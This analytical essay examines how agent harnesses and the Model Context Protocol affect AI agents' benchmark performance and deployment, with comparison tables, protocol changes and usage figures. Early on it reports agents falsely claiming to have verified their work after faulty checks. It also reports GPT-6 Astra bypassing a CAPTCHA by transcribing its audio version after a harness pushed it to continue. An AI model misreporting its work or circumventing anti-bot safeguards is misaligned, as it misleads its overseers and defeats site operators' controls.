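Harnesses have helped agents check their work less than one might expect. Li and colleagues reviewed the 45 hard command-line tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the agent ended with a report in which it claimed to have verified all the requirements. One task was to design a game console whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. The agent compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output, found no mismatches and declared success. When openJiuwen prompted it to check again, it repeated the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

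Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around automatic checks that run before the harness accepts a claim that a task is complete. Switching off all six checks changed the average score by less than 0.12 at every model size, and every confidence interval included zero. The test covered only 18 tasks, but the result was not what Wang and Huang had hoped to find.

Finally, the harness has to end the run. If it treats every normal exit as success, it will accept work the agent never did. Of 357 runs that Wang and Huang analysed, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally. Preventing early stops is also risky. GPT-6 Astra stopped in three harnesses when it met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. openJiuwen twice sent an automatic message telling the agent to continue. It then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed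 the audio version of the test and completed the task. This earned full marks on the benchmark, although a company might well have preferred the agent to stop.

### Comparisons that found little difference

Far more engineering has gone into Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, than into most research harnesses, so one would expect them to do better. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

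METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier measurement of the model in ReAct, a bare loop of acting and seeing the result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurement of that model in Triframe, which makes several model calls before each action to advise on strategy, propose actions, and rate the proposals. To account for chance, METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the results (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

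Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result, which suggests that the budget wasn't holding it back. The comparison is still limited because METR's tasks run without human input, whereas people mostly use both products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. A model specialised for Codex might also have done better, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A smaller gain could still matter, and a non-significant result doesn't rule it out.

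Each product was also compared with whichever of two established harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, seemed better for its model. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands software kit. The gaps between harnesses were at most eight points, and the confidence interval included zero for all but the largest. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The harnesses failed in different ways, and each harness's pattern was the same with both models. For example, OpenCode runs tended to idle until time ran out, while OpenHands runs more often failed at verification or hit the limit on turns.

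*SWE-Bench Pro V2* appears to find an even smaller effect. In its analysis, the task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for only 0.3%. But it compared only three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three harnesses (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode). Eight of the nine pairings solved between 89.9% and 97.7% of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to help.

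Averaged over the three models, the harnesses solved 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2% of tasks, a three-point spread that accounts for the 0.3% of variance. Nearly any harness effect looks tiny as a share of variance, because most of the variance comes from differences between tasks and the luck of single runs. If one harness solved 45.9% of a set of tasks and another solved 55.4%, the choice of harness would explain only about 0.9% of the variance.

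### Comparisons that found large differences

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks on the original SWE-bench Pro in the SEAL leaderboard's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9 points separating the six leading models in the standard harness. Zhang and colleagues argue from such cases that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model.

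This pair of scores is weaker evidence than an experiment, though. Zhang and colleagues took them from a leaderboard run by the company Morph, and scores collected this way may differ in more than the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, cautions against reading a similar collection of SWE-bench Verified scores as a controlled experiment. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that on the original SWE-bench Pro, one frontier model with network access copied the reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those successes held up with GitHub blocked. Nothing shows that Claude Code's 55.4% came from copying, but a harness with better web access could have scored higher on the original version without being better at programming.

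*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three harnesses on GAIA, a set of general questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace published predictions in advance, then gave five models three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). One harness was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before a fresh session carried it out. On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

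That figure leaves out runs affected by a technical error in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. A more serious problem is that the ReAct harness had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two harnesses that had the same tools improved Opus 4.7's odds of success by similar amounts over ReAct. Much of the 28 points may therefore reflect the tools rather than the planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so an explicit planning step probably helped more than it would have with reasoning on.

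Li and colleagues tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on three benchmarks. These are the shares of tasks solved on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, in per cent:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 (Codex) |
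| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | Not tested |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by eight points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in Pi. Each task had only one counted run, so the difference between Claude Opus 5's 36 successes in OpenHands and 31 in Claude Code could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop to 19 in Pi. On the other two benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored best in its developer's own harness, but GPT-6 Astra never scored best in its own developer's harness. Higher spending didn't reliably help either. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

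### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent gap between harnesses comes from the interactive puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports best scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on games outside the public set.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives models from every developer the same minimal interface. Between requests, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context features instead. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

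| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at equal effort is at least as striking, at 36 points on maximum effort and 45 on high. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, so a larger budget can't explain its lead. On the games both harnesses solved, it used 49% fewer tokens. In the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly raised the score, presumably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding so often. With its earlier reasoning preserved, the model scored 96.7% even with effort set to none.

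The near-perfect score needed both the stronger model and the better memory, so TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its title. In the Standard harness, without the adapter, the new model scored 55 points higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the context features, preserved reasoning and compaction, in July, its score on the easier-to-obtain public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. That was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

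Whether the adapter raised P* is less clear. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and Codex, and it had trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so somebody could pair GPT-6 Astra with these features as soon as the model existed. The rise in P* therefore came with the new model, and a customer who switches from a harness that discards reasoning to one that keeps it makes a deployment gain. Another pairing may even have reached the higher P* first. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia let Claude Opus 5 clear every level of ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't say on which set of games.

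### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the quality of the baseline harness. ARC Prize made its Standard harness deliberately minimal, whereas METR compared Claude Code and Codex with harnesses that already suited the models. In a study by Hu and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% on ProgramBench in mini-SWE-agent and 52.3% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The model scored 50.3% in a simple harness that combined the researchers' five kinds of component, which reduces Claude Code's advantage to 2.1 points.

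A harness can appear to improve a model by almost any amount if the harness it is compared with is poor enough. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which GPT-5 solved 46% of a small set of programming tasks in SWE-agent, a harness built for such tasks, and 12% in a general-purpose one. That gap mainly shows how badly an unsuitable harness can perform.

How much a harness adds also depends on whether the task fits in the context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With a context window of only 20,480 tokens, the improved configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a wide window, the two configurations had similar results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Memory management can hardly help when everything fits. The ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, last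 long enough to overflow the window, and what the player learns early remains relevant until the end.

Fixing a reported bug usually means finding the fault, changing a few functions and running the tests. A capable model can follow these familiar steps with only a shell. Writing a program from scratch or researching an obscure question takes more coordination. The field of work can also matter, even within one benchmark. On a set of 99 professional tasks, Li and colleagues found that, with Kimi K3, openJiuwen beat Pi by 25 points on the life-science tasks but trailed it by two on computing and mathematics.

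Which harness suits a model depends on how the model behaves as well as how strong it is. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most of the shell commands it runs in Pi, so Pi's lack of a default limit rarely harms it. Kimi K3 makes more malformed calls and benefits from openJiuwen's separate tools for writing and editing. Some harnesses do seem better regardless of the model, at least among similar models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models on 350 programming tasks, three times each, and Hermes Agent had the highest average success rate with all three models.

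### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, better models should gain less from it. Public scores on SWE-bench Verified fit that expectation. Hu and colleagues note that OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

This decline is partly arithmetic, because a harness that prevents half of a model's failures adds 30 points to a model that scores 40% but only five to one that scores 90%. Measuring the share of failures prevented corrects for this. By that measure, the OpenHands advantage still shrank, from 29% of mini-SWE-agent's failures to 16%. But another harness in the same data, listed only as Tools, prevented nearly the same share of failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) as with Claude 4 Sonnet (21%).

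Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, running five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. For Qwen, OpenCode's lead narrowed from about six points (18 tasks) with the weakest model to 2.7 points (eight tasks) with the strongest, a change that could plausibly be due to chance. There was no steady trend among the DeepSeek models. OpenCode helped the weakest only a little and the middle ones more, and with the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 34.3% against mini-SWE-agent's 33.7%.

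On open-ended work, the result was the opposite. In a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest model in each family consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 tasks in which the agent must use an existing code repository to reach a practical goal. Models benefited from OpenCode there only from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onwards. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised the scores of the two newest models by 8.8 and 7.3 points.

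The researchers think weak models can't reliably use the additional tools and longer workflows that a complex harness offers. They also suggest that developers may have trained recent models heavily on bug fixing, which would make a harness less necessary for that work. If so, the shrinking gains on SWE-bench Pro are weak evidence of how much a harness helps a strong model with an unfamiliar kind of task.

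The GAIA results show a similar split. After Starace removed the runs with technical errors, the gap between the best and worst harness on the easier questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, and concluded that the prediction had failed.

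This evidence against shrinking gains is weaker than it looks. The gaps on the harder questions all involve the ReAct harness, which has different tools, and GPT-5.5, also among the strongest models tested, had a gap of only six points on those questions. A gap between the best and worst harness can also come from a harness that lowers accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5's large gap on the easier questions arose mainly because the plan-first harness lowered its accuracy to 22.6%, so avoiding that harness would have provided most of the benefit.

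Other benchmarks don't show a steady decline either. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's success rate was between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models' average scores varied less between harnesses, but the share of tasks they fully completed still depended on the harness. For example, with GLM-5.3, OpenCode completed 13.5 percentage points more of the general tasks than Codex did. An agent that does 90% of a task gets most of the credit in an average score, but the user may still have to finish the work by hand.

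Wang and Huang conclude that their four model sizes can't establish how a harness's advantage changes with model size. A harness that no small model could operate made the advantage seem to grow with size, a ceiling on the scores made it seem to shrink, and including a model from a different family made it seem to peak in the middle. Very low scores can also limit the gap between harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap on Terminal-Bench 4 is only six points, but it solves fewer than one task in ten, so its score can't fall far when the harness changes.

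The results fit a gain that rises and then falls as models get stronger better than one that declines steadily. A model that is too weak can't use the harness, a model that has nearly mastered the tasks has little left to gain, and models in between gain the most. If so, harder tasks would move the peak towards stronger models. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has tested the same well-built harnesses across a wide range of both models and task difficulty with enough repeated runs.

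The most elaborate harness doesn't always produce the best pairing. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest on one of the three benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra in Pi, a harness with four tools, scored highest on the other two. A new harness for hard command-line work would have to beat the current best score of 60.3% to raise P*. Raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30.2% in Pi to the 57.1% it already reaches in OpenHands would nearly double the number of tasks it solves but leave P* unchanged.

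## What a tool-connection protocol changes

An agent with a strong model and a good harness can still get stuck if it can't access the software it needs for its work. A tool-connection protocol makes that access easy to set up but changes very little else, as one call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows.

### One call from discovery to result

Suppose the agent has fixed the coupon bug and now has to file the ticket. Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hurdle*, describe a third program besides the host and the server. This is the client, which works inside the host and exchanges messages with servers. The call then goes as follows:

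1. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each.
2. The host adds these definitions to the model's context.
3. The model writes a call that names a tool, say "create_ticket", and fills in a title and a priority.
4. The client sends the call to the server. In a sample request from Model Context Protocol (2026), the tool is "search" and its only argument is the word "otters".
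5. The server translates the call into the tracker's own commands, and the tracker stores the ticket.
6. The server returns the result, such as a ticket number, and the host adds it to the conversation for the model to read.

Some calls need a person's approval. A server can pause a call to request confirmation, such as "Delete 3 files?" Under the July 2026 version, the client then resends the original call with the user's answer attached.

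The connection does not change the model's weights. The harness runs the same loop it already used for shell commands and file edits, and the tracker does only what it could already do for an employee with a login. The connection adds only the server's translation and the text of tool definitions and results in the context.

### A thousand connectors or 110 implementations

If every pairing of an application and a service needs its own connector, connecting n applications to m services takes n × m connectors. With a shared standard, each application and service implements the standard once, so the number of implementations approaches n + m in the ideal case, as the Japanese technology site @IT explains. Ten applications and 100 services would need 1,000 connectors without the standard but only 110 implementations with it. Adding an eleventh application would take 100 new connectors without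 the standard and one implementation with it.

The real saving is smaller because nobody would have built all 1,000 connectors. If users wanted only 150 of them, the standard would save 40 pieces of work, and if they wanted fewer than 110, it would add work. Implementing the standard is also only part of the job. According to Model Context Protocol, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which determines who may use which service and for what. Some newer features reduce that work too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes one that lets an administrator approve a connection once for a whole organisation, so employees have it when they first log in.

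These savings are deployment gains. If one of the ten applications already has a good hand-written connector to the tracker, connecting the other nine through MCP gives nine more groups of users an agent that can file tickets, but P* stays the same.

### Credit for a newly connected tool

The exception is a service that no agent could use before, such as a closed database. The first working connection makes a task that needs the service possible and raises P* on that task from zero.

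To measure how much of that gain is due to the protocol, one could run the same model with no tool, with the tool connected by hand, and with the tool connected through MCP. If the success rates were 0%, 90% and 90%, the tool would account for the whole gain. One would expect a result like this, since both connections can send the tracker the same command and return the same ticket number.

The protocol affects when the gain arrives. If a hand-written connector would have taken two weeks, MCP brought the rise in P* forward by up to two weeks. If nobody would ever have paid for the connectors a job needs, the capability gain itself is due to the protocol.

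This argument is weakest for agents that can program. Willison (2025) wrote in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer used MCP at all with coding agents. He found command-line programs and libraries, such as one that controls a web browser, more effective for the same goals. An agent with a shell may also be able to read a service's documentation and write its own connector in a few minutes. As agents get better at this, a ready-made standard saves them less time and contributes less to what they can do.

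### How connected tools can lower performance

Tool definitions take up space in the context before the agent does any work. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent with 58 tools across five servers. The tool definitions total about 55,000 tokens, including 26,000 for GitHub, a code-hosting service, and 21,000 for Slack, a messaging service. Connecting Jira, an issue tracker, would add another 17,000. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

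A long list also makes mistakes more likely. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

Tool results also take up space in the context. If a user tells an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer record, the whole transcript enters the context when the agent fetches it, and the model then has to write it all out again to save it. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The model may also make errors when it copies that much text.

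Song and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy. They gave six commercial models, including GPT-4, Claude-4 and DeepSeek-V3, access to 30 suites of MCP tools for web search, encyclopedia lookup, mathematics and programming questions. They then compared the models' scores on 25 existing test sets with and without MCP:

| Type of task | Average change in score with MCP | Input tokens, as a multiple of the amount without MCP |
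|---|---|---|
| Completing video captions and how-to articles | −1.4% | 3.25 to 236.5 |
| Reasoning, mostly exam questions | −10.2% | 22.5 to 81.4 |
| Writing short Python programs | −17.0% | 53.9 to 212.7 |

Scores fell by an average of 9.5% across the three types. These figures are relative changes, and the one for programming may be too large, since the paper's scores for the two programming sets imply a fall of about 14%. Results also varied widely. With MCP, Qwen-2.5's score on a set of basic Python problems dropped from 0.79 to 0.38. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4 rose from 0.39 to 0.65, while Claude-4 fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

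This is weak evidence against MCP as people normally use it. The test sets were designed for models working alone and seldom require a tool. The researchers instructed the model in each prompt to use MCP tools, and they analysed only the runs in which it did. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when a model looks up something it didn't need. The runs with a tool call may also have involved harder questions. Song and colleagues didn't test the same tools connected by hand, so they can't separate the effect of the protocol from that of irrelevant search results. Newer models may handle tools better.

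The study did include 160 prompts that require outside information, such as today's weather. For these, it measured whether the model called a suitable tool, but not whether the final answer was correct. When the prompt didn't mention tools, GPT-4 called a suitable tool in its first reply 10% of the time, and Claude-4 did so 38% of the time. After one follow-up message, the rates rose to 34% and 86%. A connection can't help on a task if the model doesn't use it, so at least some of the potential gain depends on the model and on how the harness prompts it.

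### Tool search and code execution

Anthropic addresses long lists of tool definitions with tool search. The harness initially loads only a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps a few tools that the agent uses constantly. When the model needs to do something on GitHub, it searches for "github", and the harness loads the full definitions of matching tools. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the context used before work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

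Tool search also raised accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model gained fewer points, but tool search prevented a similar share of its failures, 42% compared with 49% for Opus 4. Stacklok, which sells a competing product, points out that Anthropic hasn't published the experiments or the data.

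Most of this improvement probably comes from undoing the harm done by the full tool library. An agent that started with only the three to five tools it needed would presumably do at least as well as one that had to search for them first, though Anthropic doesn't report that comparison. If that guess is right, the full library had been lowering Opus 4's score by roughly the 25 points it gained. Hand-written connectors need definitions too, so the problem isn't specific to MCP. But MCP made it easy to connect 50 tools when five would do, and the harm grew with the number of tools.

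Tool search might add capability when nobody can know in advance which tools a job will require. Definitions for thousands of tools can take up hundreds of thousands of tokens, which may not fit in the context. Even then, the improvement comes from the harness, which can offer the same search over tools connected in other ways. Spring's *Smart Tool Selection* (2025) describes a version for a general programming framework. In preliminary tests, it used 34% to 64% fewer tokens with OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini models.

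Code execution mainly reduces the space that results take up. The harness presents the tools as functions, and the model writes a program that calls them. In the transcript example, the program can pass the text straight from Google Drive to the customer record without the model reading it. Anthropic gives a worked example in which this approach, along with loading only the definitions the agent needs, reduces usage from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. These figures describe one favourable case and aren't test results.

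Anthropic's measured savings are smaller. On complex research tasks, average usage fell from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, or 37%. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of internal knowledge retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. In a comparison by the analyst firm AIMultiple, code execution cut input tokens from 771,000 with ordinary MCP calls to 165,000. Output tokens, which usually cost more each, rose by a factor of 2.2 because the model had to write the programs, but the total still fell by 77%. The approach also requires a secure environment for running the model's code.

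Code execution more plausibly adds capability than tool search does. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model has to find which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budgets. With ordinary calls, it receives more than 2,000 expense items and has to add them up itself. With code execution, a short program adds them up exactly and the model reads only the names of those who overspent. A model connected by hand to the same expense system would have the same problem with ordinary calls, so the program does more than fix a problem the protocol created. But code execution didn't necessarily raise P*, since an agent with a shell could already have written a script that called the expense system directly.

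### Perplexity's return to direct connections

The search company Perplexity apparently decided that direct connections suited its own systems better. According to Cerebras' *The Debate of MCP vs. CLI Centers on Speed* (2026), Perplexity's chief technology officer, Denis Yarats, said in a talk that the company was moving away from MCP and back to command-line tools and application programming interfaces (APIs), the services' own interfaces for other programs. Noqta's *Perplexity Drops MCP Internally, Shifts to APIs and CLIs for AI Agents* dates the talk to 11 March 2026 and says the change applied to internal use. It gives the reasons as the tokens that tool definitions consume and friction in authentication. Noqta labels the article as the work of an "AI Bot", so its account of his reasons needs some caution.

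If the reports are accurate, they suggest that the capability comes from the tools rather than the protocol, because Perplexity evidently expected its agents to work at least as well without MCP. They don't show that MCP fails as a way to spread tools. Connecting one application to m services takes m hand-written connectors without MCP and m + 1 implementations with it, so MCP saves a company labour only if somebody else writes the servers. Perplexity also has engineers who can write and maintain connectors. MCP is much more useful when many applications need the same services, or when a user has no programmer to ask.

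The overhead that Perplexity reportedly objected to has since fallen for some users. According to IntuitionLabs, Claude Code now by default loads only tool names and server instructions at the start of a session, instead of full MCP definitions.

### The stateless revision of July 2026

MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 was the largest since its launch and was meant mainly to make servers easier to run at scale. In the previous version, a client using a remote server typically began with a handshake, in which the server issued a session number that the client had to include in every later request. This was simple with one copy of the server, but an operator running many copies to handle heavy traffic had to either keep sending each client's requests to the same copy or have all the copies share a record of every session.

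The revision removed the handshake and the session. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity and abilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. An ordinary load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, can send each one to the next copy in line. Clients can also store and reuse a server's list of tools for as long as the server permits. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) presents the change as a response to traffic that was already rising.

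A post from Model Context Protocol (2026) on the release candidate shows the same tool call in the old and new formats. Both call the tool "search" with the argument "otters", and only the surrounding information differs. The model receives the same definition, generates the same call and should get the same result. The change is almost purely a deployment gain, because it lets a server's owner handle more calls without changing what any one call can do.

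The revision may have one small effect on performance. A server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in later calls. The MCP project considers this often more powerful than hidden session data, since the model can reason about the identifiers and pass them between tools. But it offers no measurements, and servers could already issue such identifiers before July. @IT points out that if the agent carries intermediate results in the conversation, rather than just a short identifier, they take up more and more of the context as the work goes on.

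An extension called Tasks lets a server answer a call for a long job with a reference to the job in progress. The client checks on it later, and the agent can do other work in the meantime. A programmer could do the same with two ordinary tools, one that starts the job and one that reports on it, so the extension mostly saves programmers from designing their own versions.

### Skills over MCP

A tool's definition specifies which arguments are valid, but it often omits what a competent user would know. Anthropic gives the example of a tool for creating support tickets. The definition allows a due date but doesn't specify the date format, and it allows an escalation level without explaining how that relates to the ticket's priority. When Anthropic added sample calls to tool definitions without changing the tools themselves, accuracy on complex arguments rose from 72% to 90% in its internal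 tests.

Skills extend this idea to whole procedures. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts and other material. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025) described MCP as the way to connect Claude to tools, and skills as the way to teach it how to do things. That division became less clear on 24 November 2026, when Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta of Skills over MCP, which lets a server supply skills along with its tools. OpenAI had added support for the same extension to its plugins on 26 August, according to Arcade, a vendor of agent tools.

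Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit*, describes how MCP servers supply their own skills. The client requests a list of the server's skills, retrieves the one it needs, and reads its files through the channel that MCP already used for documents. Each skill comes with a manifest that gives the size and checksum of every file. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed. Previously, users had to write such guidance into their prompts or maintain their own skills.

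Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* reports that Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian, the company behind Jira, already offer skills this way. Claude loads a skill only when needed, and the user installs nothing. For the coupon bug, an agent using a skill from the tracker's owner might search for duplicate tickets first, attach the failed test and choose a severity by the company's rules. The agent could already create a ticket, but with the skill, an engineer might not have to correct it.

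Skills over MCP makes gains in agent capability harder to separate from gains in deployment speed. The protocol distributes instructions, which are part of what a harness supplies to the model. Such parts of a harness can raise an agent's score, as Hu and colleagues' specialised subagents did.

As with Claude Code, any rise in P* comes when a skill first works, and sending it to every connected customer is a deployment gain. P* doesn't rise at all if a customer had already written equally good instructions, so a test of a skill has to compare it with the best instructions a user has already written, as well as with no instructions.

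Skills also make such tests harder to repeat. A server's owner can revise a skill at any time, and users receive the new version with the server's other updates. A model's success rate in Claude Code might then change even though Anthropic has changed neither the model nor Claude Code. Anyone who measures that rate will have to record which version of each skill the agent used, which they can do with the checksums in the manifest.

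## How widely agents are used, and with what output

Counts of users, downloads and tool calls show how far existing agents have spread, but they can't show whether P* has risen. By nearly every count, MCP and coding agents spread very quickly in 2025 and 2026. Where researchers could also measure finished output, it rose much less than use did.

### Downloads and tool calls

Programmers who build an MCP client or server usually start from a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code. @IT cites the MCP project's July 2026 announcement that the main SDKs were being downloaded nearly 500 million times a month. The TypeScript and Python versions had each passed a billion total downloads.

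Many of these downloads are probably automated. A company's build server, which assembles and tests its software, may reinstall every library whenever somebody changes the code. If it does this 200 times a day, it adds 6,000 downloads a month, even if nobody uses the finished connection. The count can also miss heavy use, because a server installed once may answer millions of calls.

Tool calls are a closer measure of use. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026 and more than doubled during August. The foundation doesn't give the January figure, so the total number of calls can't be calculated from this growth.

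OpenAI was also expanding ChatGPT's MCP support at the time, including support for tools that take actions, so some of the growth came from wider access. A single request can also lead to several calls. To prepare a user for a meeting, ChatGPT may check a calendar, search Slack and email, and open files in Google Drive. Calls can therefore grow much faster than users or completed jobs.

MCP use also grew outside ChatGPT. Resend, a service for sending email from software, had twice as many MCP calls in August as in July and passed a million a month. Railway, a cloud hosting company, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% over the same period. Neither figure measures what users got done, which Pinterest has tried to estimate. @IT reports that Pinterest's MCP tools are used about 66,000 times a month and save about 7,000 working hours, or a little over six minutes per use.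 The saving is the company's own estimate, not a measured comparison with staff who lacked the tools.

### From reading data to taking actions

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning checked samples and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

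Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer drove most of the shift. Only 36% of published tools take actions, so users evidently favoured the servers that offer action tools.

The 65% is estimated from server downloads, so it doesn't measure the share of calls that take actions. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 18 tools for clicking and typing and two for reading pages, each installation adds 18 to the action count and two to the perception count, even if the agent only ever reads pages.

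The shift also does not show that agents gained the ability to act, because a coding harness could already edit files and run commands with its own tools before anyone connected it to an MCP server. The figures may partly reflect which actions people chose to route through MCP.

Most action tools support work of moderate consequence, such as editing files, but Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Actual use seems more cautious than the supply of tools might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess nearly a million tool calls made through the company's API. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

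The number of published tools grew 36-fold in the 13 months to February 2026. Among new MCP servers, the share showing signs of help from a coding agent in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. As servers become easier to write, the number published becomes a weaker measure of demand.

### How people use coding agents

Anthropic said the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, but again gave no total. By June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) put average use at 20 hours a week per user. That report analyses about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%.

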